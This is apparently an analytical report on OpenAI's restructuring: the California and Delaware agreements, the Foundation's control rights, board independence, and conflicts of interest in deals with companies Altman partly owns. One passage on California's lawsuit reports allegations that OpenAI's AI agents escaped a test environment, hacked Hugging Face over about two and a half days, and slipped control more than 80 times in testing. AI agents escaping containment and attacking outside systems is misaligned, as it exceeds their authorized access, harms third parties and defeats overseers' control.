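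On 5 May 2025 OpenAI dropped its December 2024 plan to end the nonprofit's control of the business. *Not For Private Gain* (2025), an update from the letter's signatories, said this might be a step in the right direction, but that OpenAI had published too few details to be sure. It asked what "control" would mean under Delaware's default rules, a question that was not answered until the October agreements.

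Jennings's office says OpenAI changed its plan after "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta, and OpenAI had also credited its talks with them. The two attorneys general had leverage that the letter-writers lacked, because either of them could have sued to block the deal and some of OpenAI's investors had made their money conditional on a new structure. But the reversal also came 18 days after the open letter and about two months after Gonzalez Rogers had offered Musk an early trial, so it is impossible to say which pressure was decisive.

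The attorneys general preserved a great deal compared with OpenAI's first plan, but compared with the structure OpenAI already had, they mostly kept the nonprofit from losing powers it held. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, calls the first plan "an all but total expropriation" and compares the final deal to a mugging in which the mugger demands all your money and settles for half. He is right that a bad opening offer makes almost any later one look generous, but his analogy assumes that the nonprofit's old profit rights were worth more than its new shares, which is unproven.

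Jennings says fair financial treatment of the nonprofit was one of her three aims. She does not say in her statement whether her review raised the 26% share.

### Control through Class N shares

The promises to California are in the California Attorney General's 28-clause *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October. Clause 2 gives the Foundation control of the company through a special class of stock, Class N. While the Foundation holds these shares, it has the sole power to appoint the company's directors and can also remove them. "Sole" applies only to appointments, so other shareholders may also have some power to remove directors.

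Class N shares are separate from the Foundation's 26% stake. Aguilar and Bracy (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell its whole stake and still choose the company's board. It could also keep the stake and give up control, because clause 2 leaves that decision to the Foundation's own board.

Under Clause 7, the company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission or its governance guidelines, issue more Class N shares, or sell itself. It also needs approval for "any sale of material assets" of the company and its subsidiaries, taken as a whole. This requirement matters most for the movement of resources, but it sets a high threshold. The company could probably license one research project to a director's start-up without reaching it, and the requirement does not cover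 purchases from the start-up.

### The Safety and Security Committee

Clauses 8 to 11 give the nonprofit a say in how the company builds and releases its models. The company must sign a contract that gives the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the Foundation's board, an effective right to approve company actions on safety and security. The committee can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all the board's meetings and see everything its directors regularly receive.

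The memorandum describes much of this as already in place. The committee's powers come from a September 2024 resolution, and the approval right is to be "consistent with current practice". OpenAI's new obligations are to give Bonta a copy of the contract and to notify him before materially changing the committee's authority.

Clause 8 also requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. Aguilar and Bracy object that the company's articles do not define such issues. This could affect resources if, for example, a research team asked for a fifth of the company's chips to study how to control advanced AI, as the Superalignment team did. The directors would be barred from weighing the lost revenue if they treated the request as a safety issue, but not if they treated it as a budget question. The memorandum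 does not say who classifies such a request, and in practice the company's board would probably do so first.

### Staff, research and models without charge

Clause 13 is meant to move resources from the company to the Foundation, the reverse of most transfers described so far. The company must provide, without compensation, the services and resources the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. These include employees, advanced research, intellectual property, AI models and day-to-day operational support. The list does not include computing power, but it is not exhaustive.

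This right is valuable to a charity that handed over all its employees and nearly all its research in 2019. If the Foundation wanted 20 of the company's researchers for a year to test how AI models could help design pathogens, it could ask for them and pay nothing. If the company refused, the Foundation's board would decide what was reasonable, and its decision would be final between the two. The company cannot end the arrangement without the Foundation's written consent. The arrangement should not cause tax problems either, since even a private foundation may accept free services from insiders for charitable use.

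The Foundation must use this right reasonably, and any access to research must preserve the value of the intellectual property, so the company could resist a request to publish its methods. The clause also covers only the Foundation. If a hospital spent a Foundation grant on OpenAI's models, the charitable money would return to the company as revenue.

The tie-breaking rule gives the Foundation the final decision only if someone is willing to start a dispute. The larger difficulty is that most of the people who would make a demand for the Foundation also direct the company that would have to meet it. A director on both boards who asks for 20 researchers is taking them from products he is also supposed to help succeed.

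It is not publicly clear whether the Foundation has ever used clause 13. The clause calls for a separate support and services agreement, but the memorandum does not require OpenAI to publish that agreement, give it to Bonta or report what the Foundation has requested. Schedule R of the Foundation's tax return, which covers staff and assets shared with related organisations, should eventually provide some evidence. The return for 2026, the first full year under the new structure, may not be due until November 2027.

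### Directors, independence and conflicts

Clause 14 required that, within a year, at least one "current" director besides Kolter serve only on the Foundation's board. Read literally, that might mean someone already on the board in October 2025 had to give up a seat at the company. Delaware's version requires only that two directors not serve on the company's board, and a newcomer can be one of them.

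Clause 15 requires most of the company's directors to be independent. Employees and managers do not qualify. Anyone else qualifies unless, "in the determination of the PBC Board", he has a relationship or interest that could compromise his judgement. The company's board therefore assesses its own members. For example, it could count a director as independent even if he owned a start-up that sold software to OpenAI, if it found that the sales would not sway him.

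That finding also matters because clause 16 reserves the company's audit, pay and nominating committees for independent directors. The clause also promises "robust" conflict-of-interest policies but does not specify what they must contain, when directors must recuse themselves, or who must approve a deal with a director's firm. On paper, this promise is a weaker safeguard than the National Rifle Association's detailed policy on such deals, and the NRA's audit committee still approved seven such deals after the fact.

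Clause 21 requires annual training to remind directors who sit on both the charity's and the company's boards that their duties are to the mission. Outside lawyers and the company's chief compliance officer give the training, so the charity's directors learn about their duties partly from an employee of the company they are supposed to oversee.

### The 21-day notice and its gaps

Clause 19 obliges the Foundation to give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to any of four things:

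- a change of control of the company
- a change to the company's mission
- a change to its charter that would end the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors or materially reduce its other Class N rights
- a move of either headquarters out of California

The attorney general must receive notice of a change, but the change does not need his approval. If he disliked it, he would have three weeks to negotiate or go to court, and that period does not begin until the notice is complete. He may hire experts to help with the review. The Foundation must pay the review's reasonable cost, so the charity pays even if the company wanted the change.

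The list does not include deals with companies that directors own, so OpenAI could sign a supply contract worth billions with a director's start-up without having to notify Bonta under clause 19. The Foundation's tax return might not reveal the contract either, because Schedule L covers the charity's own transactions and the buyer would be the company.

The Foundation also need not notify Bonta before it sells its 26% stake, by far its most valuable known asset, as long as it keeps the Class N shares. OpenAI could again argue that, as a Delaware corporation, it is exempt from California's rule requiring notice when a charity disposes of substantially all its assets. Similarly, a sale of the company's material assets needs the Foundation's approval under clause 7, but requires notice to Bonta only if it also changes control or one of the other listed terms.

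Some of this could come up in the meetings required by clause 18. Senior company staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee must be available twice a year. OpenAI must provide "timely information" about its operations, but the clause does not mention conflicts of interest.

### Reliance on OpenAI's information

In clause 22, Bonta agreed not to object to the recapitalization, relying on information from OpenAI and its advisers, including a statement that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. In clause 28, his office said it was unaware of any contrary facts and was relying solely on OpenAI's assertions. The memorandum therefore contains no independent finding by California that 26% was a fair share.

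This wording also protects the state. Bonta's promise not to object holds only if OpenAI left out no material facts, and he reserved all his rights. If OpenAI turned out to have misstated the total of the old profit caps, for example, he could argue that his promise no longer bound him. Unwinding the deal would be harder, particularly after the company had sold shares to the public.

Disputes over the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The memorandum sets no penalty for a breach and ends only if both sides agree in writing. Renny Hwang signed it for the nonprofit. He was deputy general counsel of OpenAI OpCo, one of the for-profit companies.

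Delaware's list of commitments covers most of the same ground, in less detail:

| | California's memorandum | Delaware's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation's power over the company's board | Sole power to appoint directors, and power to remove them | The same |
| Company's staff, research and models | Free of charge; the Foundation's board settles disputes | Access to the same resources; no mention of price or disputes |
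| Directors only on the Foundation's board | Kolter and one "current" director within a year | Two within a year, including Kolter |
| Notice | 21 days for four listed changes | "Advance notice" of significant changes in corporate governance |
| Check on the price | OpenAI's statement that the deal was fair | Review with Moelis as adviser; no valuation given |

Delaware did more to check the price, since Jennings had her own financial adviser, Moelis. But her office's statement omits Moelis's conclusion, so outsiders still cannot compare the firm's figure with OpenAI's.

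### A public charity despite its name

The OpenAI Foundation is legally a public charity, although some commentators thought the recapitalization and new name had made it a private foundation. In *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, the tax scholar Ellen Aprill explains why it still qualifies. For 2024, OpenAI also filed the *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, the form for charities other than private foundations.

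As a public charity, the Foundation may do business with its directors and their companies at a fair price, which a private foundation generally may not. If it were a private foundation, the rule on business holdings that forced the Kirby foundation to sell its Alleghany stock could also threaten the Foundation's 26% stake in the company and its control over it.

Private foundations must pay out about 5% of their investment assets each year, but the OpenAI Foundation does not have to, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the 130 billion OpenAI Foundation has other nonprofits on edge* explains. On a $130 billion stake, that would be $6.5 billion a year. The nonprofit gave $7.6 million in grants in 2024, before it held the shares. In October 2025 Bret Taylor said the Foundation would give $25 billion to health and to protection against AI's cybersecurity risks, but he gave no timetable,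 according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. At the 5% rate, the Foundation would pay out that amount in less than four years.

The Chronicle's article compares OpenAI with the Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark, which also controls a large company. Critics quoted in the article say the Danish foundation has a fully independent board and makes large, predictable grants each year. OpenAI's Foundation has no separate board and no such record of grants.

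### The first year on the two boards

OpenAI met the deadline for a second nonprofit-only director seven weeks early. On 9 September 2026, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, joined the Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee. He is a non-voting observer on the company's board, according to the OpenAI Foundation.

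The Foundation then had 11 directors, nine of whom also sat on the company's board. Two of the nine, the finance executives David Vélez and Robin Vince, had joined both boards in July. Christiano and Kolter cannot pass or block a decision if the other nine vote together.

If the other nine directors had a stake in a deal, Christiano and Kolter could form the unconflicted committee that the federal presumption of fairness requires. California's section 5233 is stricter and generally requires approval by a majority of all directors in office, without counting interested votes. If the nine had material financial interests in the deal, the two would be four votes short of the required six, and the Foundation would need approval from the attorney general or a court. This problem would arise only if the nine stood to gain personally, because a seat on the company's board is not by itself a financial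 interest.

Christiano's appointment divided people who work on AI safety. In a reply to his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, one researcher who had also been affiliated with OpenAI wrote that such ties had led safety researchers, including both of them, to behave in "low-integrity ways". The reply criticized past conduct, and by early December 2026 Christiano had been on the board for only three months, too little time to tell whether the criticism would also apply to his work there.

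### The critics' report card

Around the first anniversary of the memorandum, critics published the *OpenAI Report Card*. They apparently belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic groups, since they call a May 2026 letter to Bonta their own and the Economic Security Project says the coalition sent him a letter that spring. The letter asked for an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before OpenAI sold shares to the public, and for a check on whether OpenAI was keeping its promises.

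The critics concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements on control and board governance but not their intent. They called the overlap between the boards a structural conflict of interest and pointed to leaders' stakes in companies that deal with OpenAI. Ten state attorneys general have written to federal securities regulators about those stakes.

The facts about the boards support that grade, but the critics' case on safety is less careful. The critics write in their summary that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring. But the closures they list took place over about two years and include the Superalignment team, which OpenAI closed in May 2024, 17 months before the memorandum. They also write that the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff and resource the Safety and Security Committee properly. No clause expressly requires this, although the Foundation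 could use clause 13 to demand staff for the committee.

The critics also say OpenAI dropped safety from its mission. The short mission statement on the 2024 tax return does not mention safety. But clause 3 defines the mission as the one stated in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and Jennings's office says OpenAI's mission includes the safe development of AGI. A shorter statement on a tax return does not change the charity's legal purpose, though it may reflect OpenAI's priorities.

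OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*, its announcement of the recapitalization, calls the new structure "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry". Few rivals have a charity that can replace their directors, so the claim is defensible as a description of legal powers. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because, he said, it had never imposed its values on the business. The board's failed dismissal of Altman in November 2023 was at least an attempt to do so. OpenAI has since given the nonprofit clearer rights, but Weissman's criticism is about whether anyone will use them.

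### The subpoenas and California's lawsuit

Before the recapitalization, the attorneys general warned OpenAI's board in a joint letter, quoted by MLex, that the safe deployment of AI was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" and said their offices would enforce it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

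Several authorities responded, including some with no role in supervising OpenAI as a charity. OpenAI is neither chartered nor headquartered in Alabama, but in August the Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena under the state's consumer-protection law that defined "OpenAI" to include the Foundation. Bonta opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena at the start of October (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). Delaware's Department of Justice followed with an investigative subpoena, as Baker (2026) reported on 2 November in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*.

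California Attorney General Bonta sued the Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that hundreds of agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days, and that OpenAI had missed or ignored signs of their escape and learned what had happened only when Hugging Face told it. He also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these allegations.

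California Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singles the company out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and dealt constructively with Bonta's office.

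Bonta disputes that last point. He says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If so, the regular meetings promised in clause 18 had not given him what he needed, and he might have argued that OpenAI had broken its promise to provide timely information.

But the suit relies on California's unfair-competition statute and its public nuisance law, which covers conduct that harms rights the whole community shares, rather than on the memorandum or charity law. Bonta could have brought much the same case against an AI company with no affiliated charity. Under clause 23, the memorandum does not affect either side's rights in other litigation, so he was free to sue.

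A successful charity-law claim can return money or property to the charity, while civil penalties go to the government. If the Foundation had to pay some of those penalties, the money would come out of charitable funds. The suit shows that California can act forcefully against OpenAI, but it does not test whether Bonta can stop the charity's resources from reaching insiders. He may be looking into that separately. In July, before Bonta opened the Hugging Face investigation, Aguilar and Bracy wrote that his office had responded to their records request by confirming an "ongoing investigation" of OpenAI. They did not say what it covered.

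The Foundation could itself have required some of what Bonta now asks a judge to order. Its Safety and Security Committee oversees how the company both develops and releases models, and it can demand safeguards without having to prove a nuisance. If his allegations are accurate, the committee either did not know how the company was testing its agents or knew and did not stop it.

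## OpenAI's dealings with companies its leaders partly own

Several of OpenAI's leaders have interests in companies that deal with it. Altman, the chief executive and a member of both boards, has the largest known holdings. He owns no direct stake in OpenAI and earned a salary of $66,000 in 2024, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026), which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting. California's memorandum does not require OpenAI to notify the attorney general when it buys from a director's company.

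Altman's wealth comes from companies other than OpenAI. The Wall Street Journal's *The Opaque Investment Empire Making OpenAI’s Sam Altman Rich* (2024) valued the holdings he controlled at $2.8 billion or more in early 2024. At Musk's trial in May 2026, his lawyer, Molo, showed the court a list of nine companies that Altman had invested in and that had done business with OpenAI. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) reports that Altman's stakes in them were worth more than $2 billion on 31 December 2025.

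### The documented deals

| Company | Leaders' interest | What OpenAI bought, funded or discussed | Date | Who approved | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helion (fusion power) | Altman: about a third, worth $1.65 billion at 31 December 2025; Brockman also invested | Option on future power | 2024 | Not reported; Altman says he was recused | Signed; no power bought |
| Helion | As above | Investment of about $500 million | Reported April 2026 | OpenAI declined | Not completed |
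| Helion | As above | Right to buy up to 50 gigawatts by 2035 | March 2026 | Not reported | Signed |
| Cerebras (AI chips) | Altman: $3.2 million at 31 December 2025; Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo also hold shares | Computing contract worth $10 billion or $20 billion | About December 2025 | Not reported | Signed |
| Retro Biosciences (anti-ageing drugs) | Altman: $258 million at 31 December 2025 | Research partnership | Public by 2025 | Not reported | Begun |
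| Stoke Space (rockets) | Altman, through his family office | Purchase or controlling stake | Summer 2025 | None reported | Talks ended |
| Reddit (online forums) | Altman and affiliates: 8.7% in early 2024, worth over $600 million on listing that March | Data for training and products, $200 million | May 2024 | Board was to approve final terms | Completed |
| Rain AI (AI chips) | Altman: over $1 million invested | Chips worth $51 million | 2019 | Not reported | Non-binding; no purchase reported |
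| Sierra (customer-service AI) | Taylor: co-founder and chief executive | Status as an OpenAI "Frontier Partner" | By October 2026 | Not reported | Active |
| Merge Labs (brain implants) | Altman: helped found it, sits on its board, owns no shares | Investment | January 2026 | Not reported | Completed |

Molo's list also included Altman's $633 million stake in Stripe, a payments company, and holdings in four smaller firms. OpenAI was open about Altman's interest in one of the four, Software Applications, when it bought the company in October 2025. It announced that a fund associated with Altman held a passive stake, that other executives had led the purchase, and that the board's independent transaction and audit committees had approved it.

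### Helion

Helion, founded in 2013, is trying to generate electricity from nuclear fusion. Altman became its chairman in 2015 and put $375 million into a $500 million funding round in 2021, according to GeekWire. He told an interviewer in 2023 that he had put all his liquid wealth into Helion and Retro (Fortune, 2024).

Altman testified that in late 2022 he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and vouched for it as a good deal. The two companies signed their first agreement in 2024. He said he was "recused from it on both sides" and did not sign the agreement. OpenAI has never bought power from Helion, but Altman said the agreement was a way to have the opportunity to do so later.

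The Journal reported in April 2026 that Altman had also proposed that OpenAI put about $500 million into a $1 billion funding round for Helion. Helion had fallen behind on a promised demonstration of its technology and was running short of cash. The round would have valued it at about $35 billion, compared with $5.4 billion in January 2025.

At the earlier valuation, Altman's $1.65 billion stake was about 31% of Helion. If the $35 billion valuation included the new money and he bought no more shares, his stake would have fallen to just under 30% but risen in value to about $10.4 billion. The proposal would therefore have given him a paper gain of nearly $9 billion, more than 17 times what OpenAI was to invest, though he might not have been able to sell his stake at that valuation.

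OpenAI declined to invest in Helion. Instead it obtained a right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of power by 2035, apparently in a second agreement that Altman said was made in March 2026. He said he knew of that agreement but was not familiar with its details. He left Helion's board the same month.

The refusal is the best evidence that OpenAI's controls can stop a bad deal. In June 2026 Helion raised $465 million at a valuation of $15.5 billion (Mathur, 2026, *Nuclear startup Helion hits $15.5 billion valuation in latest funding round*). At that price, shares bought for $500 million at the $35 billion valuation would have been worth about $221 million, leaving OpenAI with a paper loss of $279 million. The Foundation's 26% share of that loss would have been about $73 million, nearly ten times what the charity gave away in 2024. The loss might have been smaller, though, because an investment by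 OpenAI might have raised the June price.

The power agreement may have helped Altman even though OpenAI bought no shares. Business Today reports that Helion cited it in talks with prospective investors. 新智元's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026), a sharply critical Chinese summary of American reporting, puts Altman's stake at $4.1 billion or more after the June round. It is unclear how much of the increase came from OpenAI's name, because data centres' demand for electricity was also pushing up the price of energy companies.

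The agreement has a commercial rationale. OpenAI needs enormous amounts of electricity and may have paid little for the right to buy it. Microsoft signed a deal with Helion in 2023 for delivery by 2028, and the steelmaker Nucor also made an agreement. The June investors included the venture firm Lightspeed and Ford's executive chair, Bill Ford. But the lead investor, Thrive Capital, also invests in OpenAI and has close ties to Altman, so the price it paid is weaker evidence of Helion's value than a price paid by an unconnected investor would be.

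Helion has no revenue, and no company has yet shown that fusion can produce commercially viable power. In September, *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) reported that Helion was hedging on when it would sell electricity. This uncertainty makes a right to buy electricity more sensible than an equity investment, because OpenAI can decline to use the right if the power does not arrive.

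While SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, was finalising a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, Altman also asked it to back Helion. SoftBank invested, and its chief executive, Masayoshi Son, handled the deal personally. There is no evidence that this changed the terms OpenAI received. But an investor in that position might have thought that backing Helion would help it with OpenAI, and that pressure would remain even if Altman recused himself from OpenAI's decisions about Helion.

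### Cerebras, Reddit and other deals

The Cerebras contract is far larger than anything OpenAI has agreed with Helion. Reuters puts it at $10 billion. *OpenAI Report Card*, the critics' review of OpenAI's first year under the memorandum, puts it at $20 billion and says the companies signed it about two months after the memorandum. Altman's stake in Cerebras was worth $3.2 million at the end of 2025, so he had little to gain from a higher price. The stake's value then rose more than sixfold in half a year, according to 新智元, as Cerebras prepared to go public with OpenAI as a major customer. On those figures he gained at least $16 million, which is small compared with the contract or his other holdings.

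The Cerebras deal is more awkward because D'Angelo and Brockman also held shares in the company. If Altman stepped aside, D'Angelo needed to leave the board's discussion too, and Brockman, OpenAI's president, was a poor choice to lead the negotiations. Other directors could still have approved the contract properly, and OpenAI had a good reason to want a supplier besides Nvidia, the dominant chipmaker.

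Altman did not step aside from the negotiations with Reddit. He testified that the deal grew out of mediation under a threat of legal action, and that the board asked him to take part because he had the most context. He said that other people were in the room and that "the board would approve any final terms". He called this arrangement "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal". Molo said Altman had an "obvious conflict".

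The board's reason for having Altman negotiate is plausible, since he knew Reddit well and could perhaps settle a dispute that others could not. But a negotiator chooses which demands to press and which to drop, and the directors who approve the final terms may never see the alternatives. The board's approval would be more credible if an adviser without a stake in Reddit had checked the price, but the press accounts mention no such check. Altman had sold his stake by the end of 2025.

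In the summer of 2025 Altman proposed that OpenAI buy the rocket company Stoke Space or take a controlling stake in it, partly to build data centres in space. He held shares in Stoke through Hydrazine, his family office, according to the Journal. No deal was made, and people close to OpenAI said in April 2026 that the talks were no longer active. Goel writes in *Did Altman eye a SpaceX rival?* that the plan would have put Altman in direct competition with Musk.

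The public knows less about Retro and Sierra. Retro is developing drugs to slow ageing and could benefit from both OpenAI's models and the prestige of working with it. Whether the charity lost anything depends on what Retro paid for the models or gave in return. For Sierra, the question is whether OpenAI gives partners discounts, early access or referrals that it would not give a comparable firm. Taylor chairs OpenAI's board, which under the memorandum decides whether such a relationship compromises a director's independence.

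### The Startup Fund and Altman's family fund

OpenAI launched the OpenAI Startup Fund in 2021 to invest in young AI companies, using money from Microsoft and other outside investors. Companies the fund backed could also get early access to OpenAI's new systems. Altman, rather than OpenAI, legally owned the fund until March 2024, when control passed to Ian Hathaway, a partner at the fund. OpenAI said it had put the fund in Altman's name because that was the quickest way to start, and that he had no financial interest in it.

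If that is right, Altman did not profit from the fund's investments. But as its legal owner, he controlled a fund that benefited from OpenAI's name and technology, and the nonprofit's board could not direct it as it could a subsidiary. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed him in 2023, said in 2024 that he had not told the board he owned the fund.

The second arrangement links Altman to Brockman. According to a letter from the House Oversight Committee (2026), the trial revealed that Brockman held stakes in two Altman-backed start-ups and a percentage of Altman's family fund. The letter does not name the fund, but if it is Hydrazine, Brockman may also have had an indirect interest in Stoke.

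Recusal normally passes a decision to a colleague, who may gain from the same deal if he shares in the same fund. Brockman also received his interest from Altman, or at least shares it with him, and might have to refuse Altman's proposals. OpenAI would need to disclose both men's interests to whoever replaced Altman on a decision, and exclude Brockman where those interests overlapped.

### What the directors knew

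When the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, it said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The Journal later reported that some directors felt they knew too little about his investments to tell how he might benefit from deals he was pursuing for OpenAI. Altman's testimony that he discussed Helion with the board in 2022 is consistent with that report, because the directors could have known about Helion without knowing about the hundreds of other start-ups in his portfolio.

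After Altman's return, a new board said it had formed an audit committee to review conflicts of interest involving directors and officers, and had strengthened its policy on them, but it did not publish the policy's details. In April 2026, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company was already "acting with the good hygiene of a public company" (Fortune, 2026), though her example was about how it measures revenue.

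Taylor testified in May 2026 that Altman had been "forthright" and "proactive and transparent" about his outside interests (Wegmann, Ramkumar and Jin, 2026, *Sam Altman's Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI's IPO*). As chairman, Taylor was well placed to know, but he was also defending his own board's oversight, and his company had a relationship with OpenAI. His testimony supports the claim that the current board knew about the main conflicts. It does not rebut the earlier directors' complaint, because he was not on the board before Altman's dismissal.

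### What recusal leaves in place

Altman said his recusal from dealings with Helion covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". That description leaves out the earlier steps of suggesting the company, deciding that the idea deserves staff time, estimating its value and negotiating a price. Altman took at least the first of these steps in the Helion investment, and more of them in the Reddit deal.

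He also said that "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI went to securing energy and computing power. He did this while chairing an energy company. An executive who knows Helion's founders well may think of Helion first and sincerely believe it is the best supplier, without intending to enrich himself. If nobody considered other suppliers, a vote at the end of the process cannot correct for that.

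The employees who reviewed the investment in Helion had doubts about the company's technology. According to the Journal, some avoided an internal Slack channel about the deal because they feared their messages might end up in court. Their boss had formally withdrawn from the decision, but they were still uneasy about evaluating his proposal. The IRS would consider a director in their position to have a conflict of interest.

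The Slack episode also weakened the record, because the audit committee could not use views that staff shared only privately or kept to themselves when it compared Helion with other investments. A stronger procedure would have allowed Altman to suggest his own companies only in writing to the committee, which could then have assigned the review to people whose pay he did not control. It would also have required offers from competing suppliers. OpenAI may have done some of this, but the public accounts do not describe it.

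Even so, recusal had some effect. Altman wanted the investment, but the staff were sceptical and OpenAI turned it down. The outcome might well have been different if he had kept control of the final decision.

### How an overpayment reaches the charity

The Foundation usually loses money indirectly, because the company makes the purchases. Suppose OpenAI overpays a supplier by $100 million for chips. If this reduces OpenAI's value by the same amount and the Foundation owns 26% of the shares, the Foundation loses $26 million. An executive who owns 10% of the supplier gains up to $10 million.

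This assumes that the whole overpayment becomes value for the supplier's shareholders. Taxes, debts or senior shareholders' claims could reduce the executive's gain, while a tax deduction could reduce OpenAI's loss. The Foundation's share may also have fallen below 26% if OpenAI has issued new shares since the recapitalization. Other investors bear the part of the loss that the Foundation doesn't.

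An executive who owns part of OpenAI bears part of any overpayment to a supplier, so his net gain is the overpayment multiplied by the difference between his share of the supplier and his share of OpenAI. Brockman's stake in OpenAI was about 3.5%. If he owned 10% of a supplier that OpenAI overpaid by $100 million, he would gain $10 million and lose $3.5 million, for a net gain of $6.5 million. Altman has no direct stake in OpenAI, so he would lose nothing directly. With about 31% of Helion, he could gain $31 million if OpenAI overpaid Helion by the same amount, more than the Foundation would lose.

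Altman's lack of equity in OpenAI was meant to keep profit from distorting his judgement about AI. But when OpenAI deals with a company he partly owns, his lack of equity also removes a financial reason for him to bargain hard for OpenAI. He still has other reasons to, such as his reputation and his job. Giving him shares in OpenAI would reduce the conflict only if they were large compared with his stake in that company.

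An executive who partly owns a supplier can gain even if OpenAI doesn't overpay it. If OpenAI signs a contract at a fair price and other investors then value the supplier more highly, the charity may lose nothing while the executive makes millions. The charity has a stronger complaint if OpenAI could have charged for its endorsement, for example by asking for shares in the supplier, but didn't.

Section 4958 might cover an overpayment by OpenAI Group PBC, because the Foundation probably controls the company through its power to choose the directors. Altman is a disqualified person because he is a voting director of the Foundation. Helion would become one too if disqualified persons held 35% of its votes, and Altman's stake was close to that, at about a third. Brockman's holding would also count towards the 35% until late 2028. The IRS would still have to show that OpenAI paid more than the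 value of what it received, which would be hard for a right to buy electricity that does not yet exist.

### The House inquiry and the ten attorneys general

On 8 May 2026 James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Altman. He asked for a briefing from the officer responsible for the audit committee's work, and for documents since 2015 about that committee and OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies. The letter set a deadline of 22 May but was not a subpoena. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Wieder's questions about the letter, according to *Oversight chair seeks information from OpenAI's Sam Altman about potential financial conflicts*.

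Comer said he wanted to ensure that executives did not use charitable donations to inflate the value of companies they owned. That description does not quite fit OpenAI, because the $500 million for Helion would have come from a company financed mostly by investors and revenue rather than by donations. The charity would have been exposed through its shares in that company. But Comer requested the right documents, because they should show who reviewed each deal and what Altman disclosed.

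Four days later, ten Republican attorneys general, led by Austin Knudsen of Montana, wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of shares to the public. They accused Altman of "a history of self-dealing" and asked the SEC to give OpenAI's filings extra scrutiny. The West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI* lists the other nine states as Alabama, Arkansas, Florida, Idaho, Iowa, Louisiana, Nebraska, Oklahoma and West Virginia.

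These officials were writing mainly on behalf of investors. According to Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026), they argued that state pension funds would be "forced buyers" because the funds hold index products that would have to include a company of OpenAI's size. They also wrote that Altman's personal interests had "only limited alignment" with OpenAI's performance. The calculation above supports that point for deals with his own companies, but it does not show that he has acted against OpenAI. Altman denied Musk's claims of self-dealing.

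Politics may have influenced both inquiries. Wegmann, Ramkumar and Jin report that Comer supported Musk's government cost-cutting project, and that critics of Musk say he and other rivals are trying to turn regulators against OpenAI. But both letters were based largely on the Journal's reporting, and their credibility doesn't depend on Musk's word.

Neither inquiry has produced a public finding. The SEC declined to comment on the letter. The critics' October 2026 report card listed the House investigation and the attorneys general's request but mentioned no result from either. Any SEC finding would concern what OpenAI told investors, and money from a securities penalty would not normally go to the Foundation.

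### What a prospectus would disclose

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1. Under Item 404 of the SEC's Regulation S-K, it must disclose transactions above $120,000 in which a director, executive officer, large shareholder or a close relative of any of them has a material interest. The company must name the person, describe the interest and give the value of the deal. It must also describe how it reviews such transactions and identify any reported deal that did not go through that review. Such a filing by OpenAI would probably reveal much of its unpublished conflict policy.

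The rule has a significant exception. An interest does not count if it comes only from a seat on the other company's board, from shares that together with other insiders' holdings are below 10%, or from both. The effect on OpenAI's deals would be uneven:

- Helion would almost certainly appear, because Altman owned about a third of it.
- Sierra would appear if its dealings with OpenAI exceeded $120,000, because Taylor runs it as well as owning shares.
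- Cerebras might not appear under this rule, despite the size of the contract, unless the insiders' shares together reached 10%.
- Reddit might not appear either, because Altman and his affiliates held 8.7%.
- Stoke would not appear unless the talks resumed, because the rule covers completed and currently proposed transactions but not abandoned ones.

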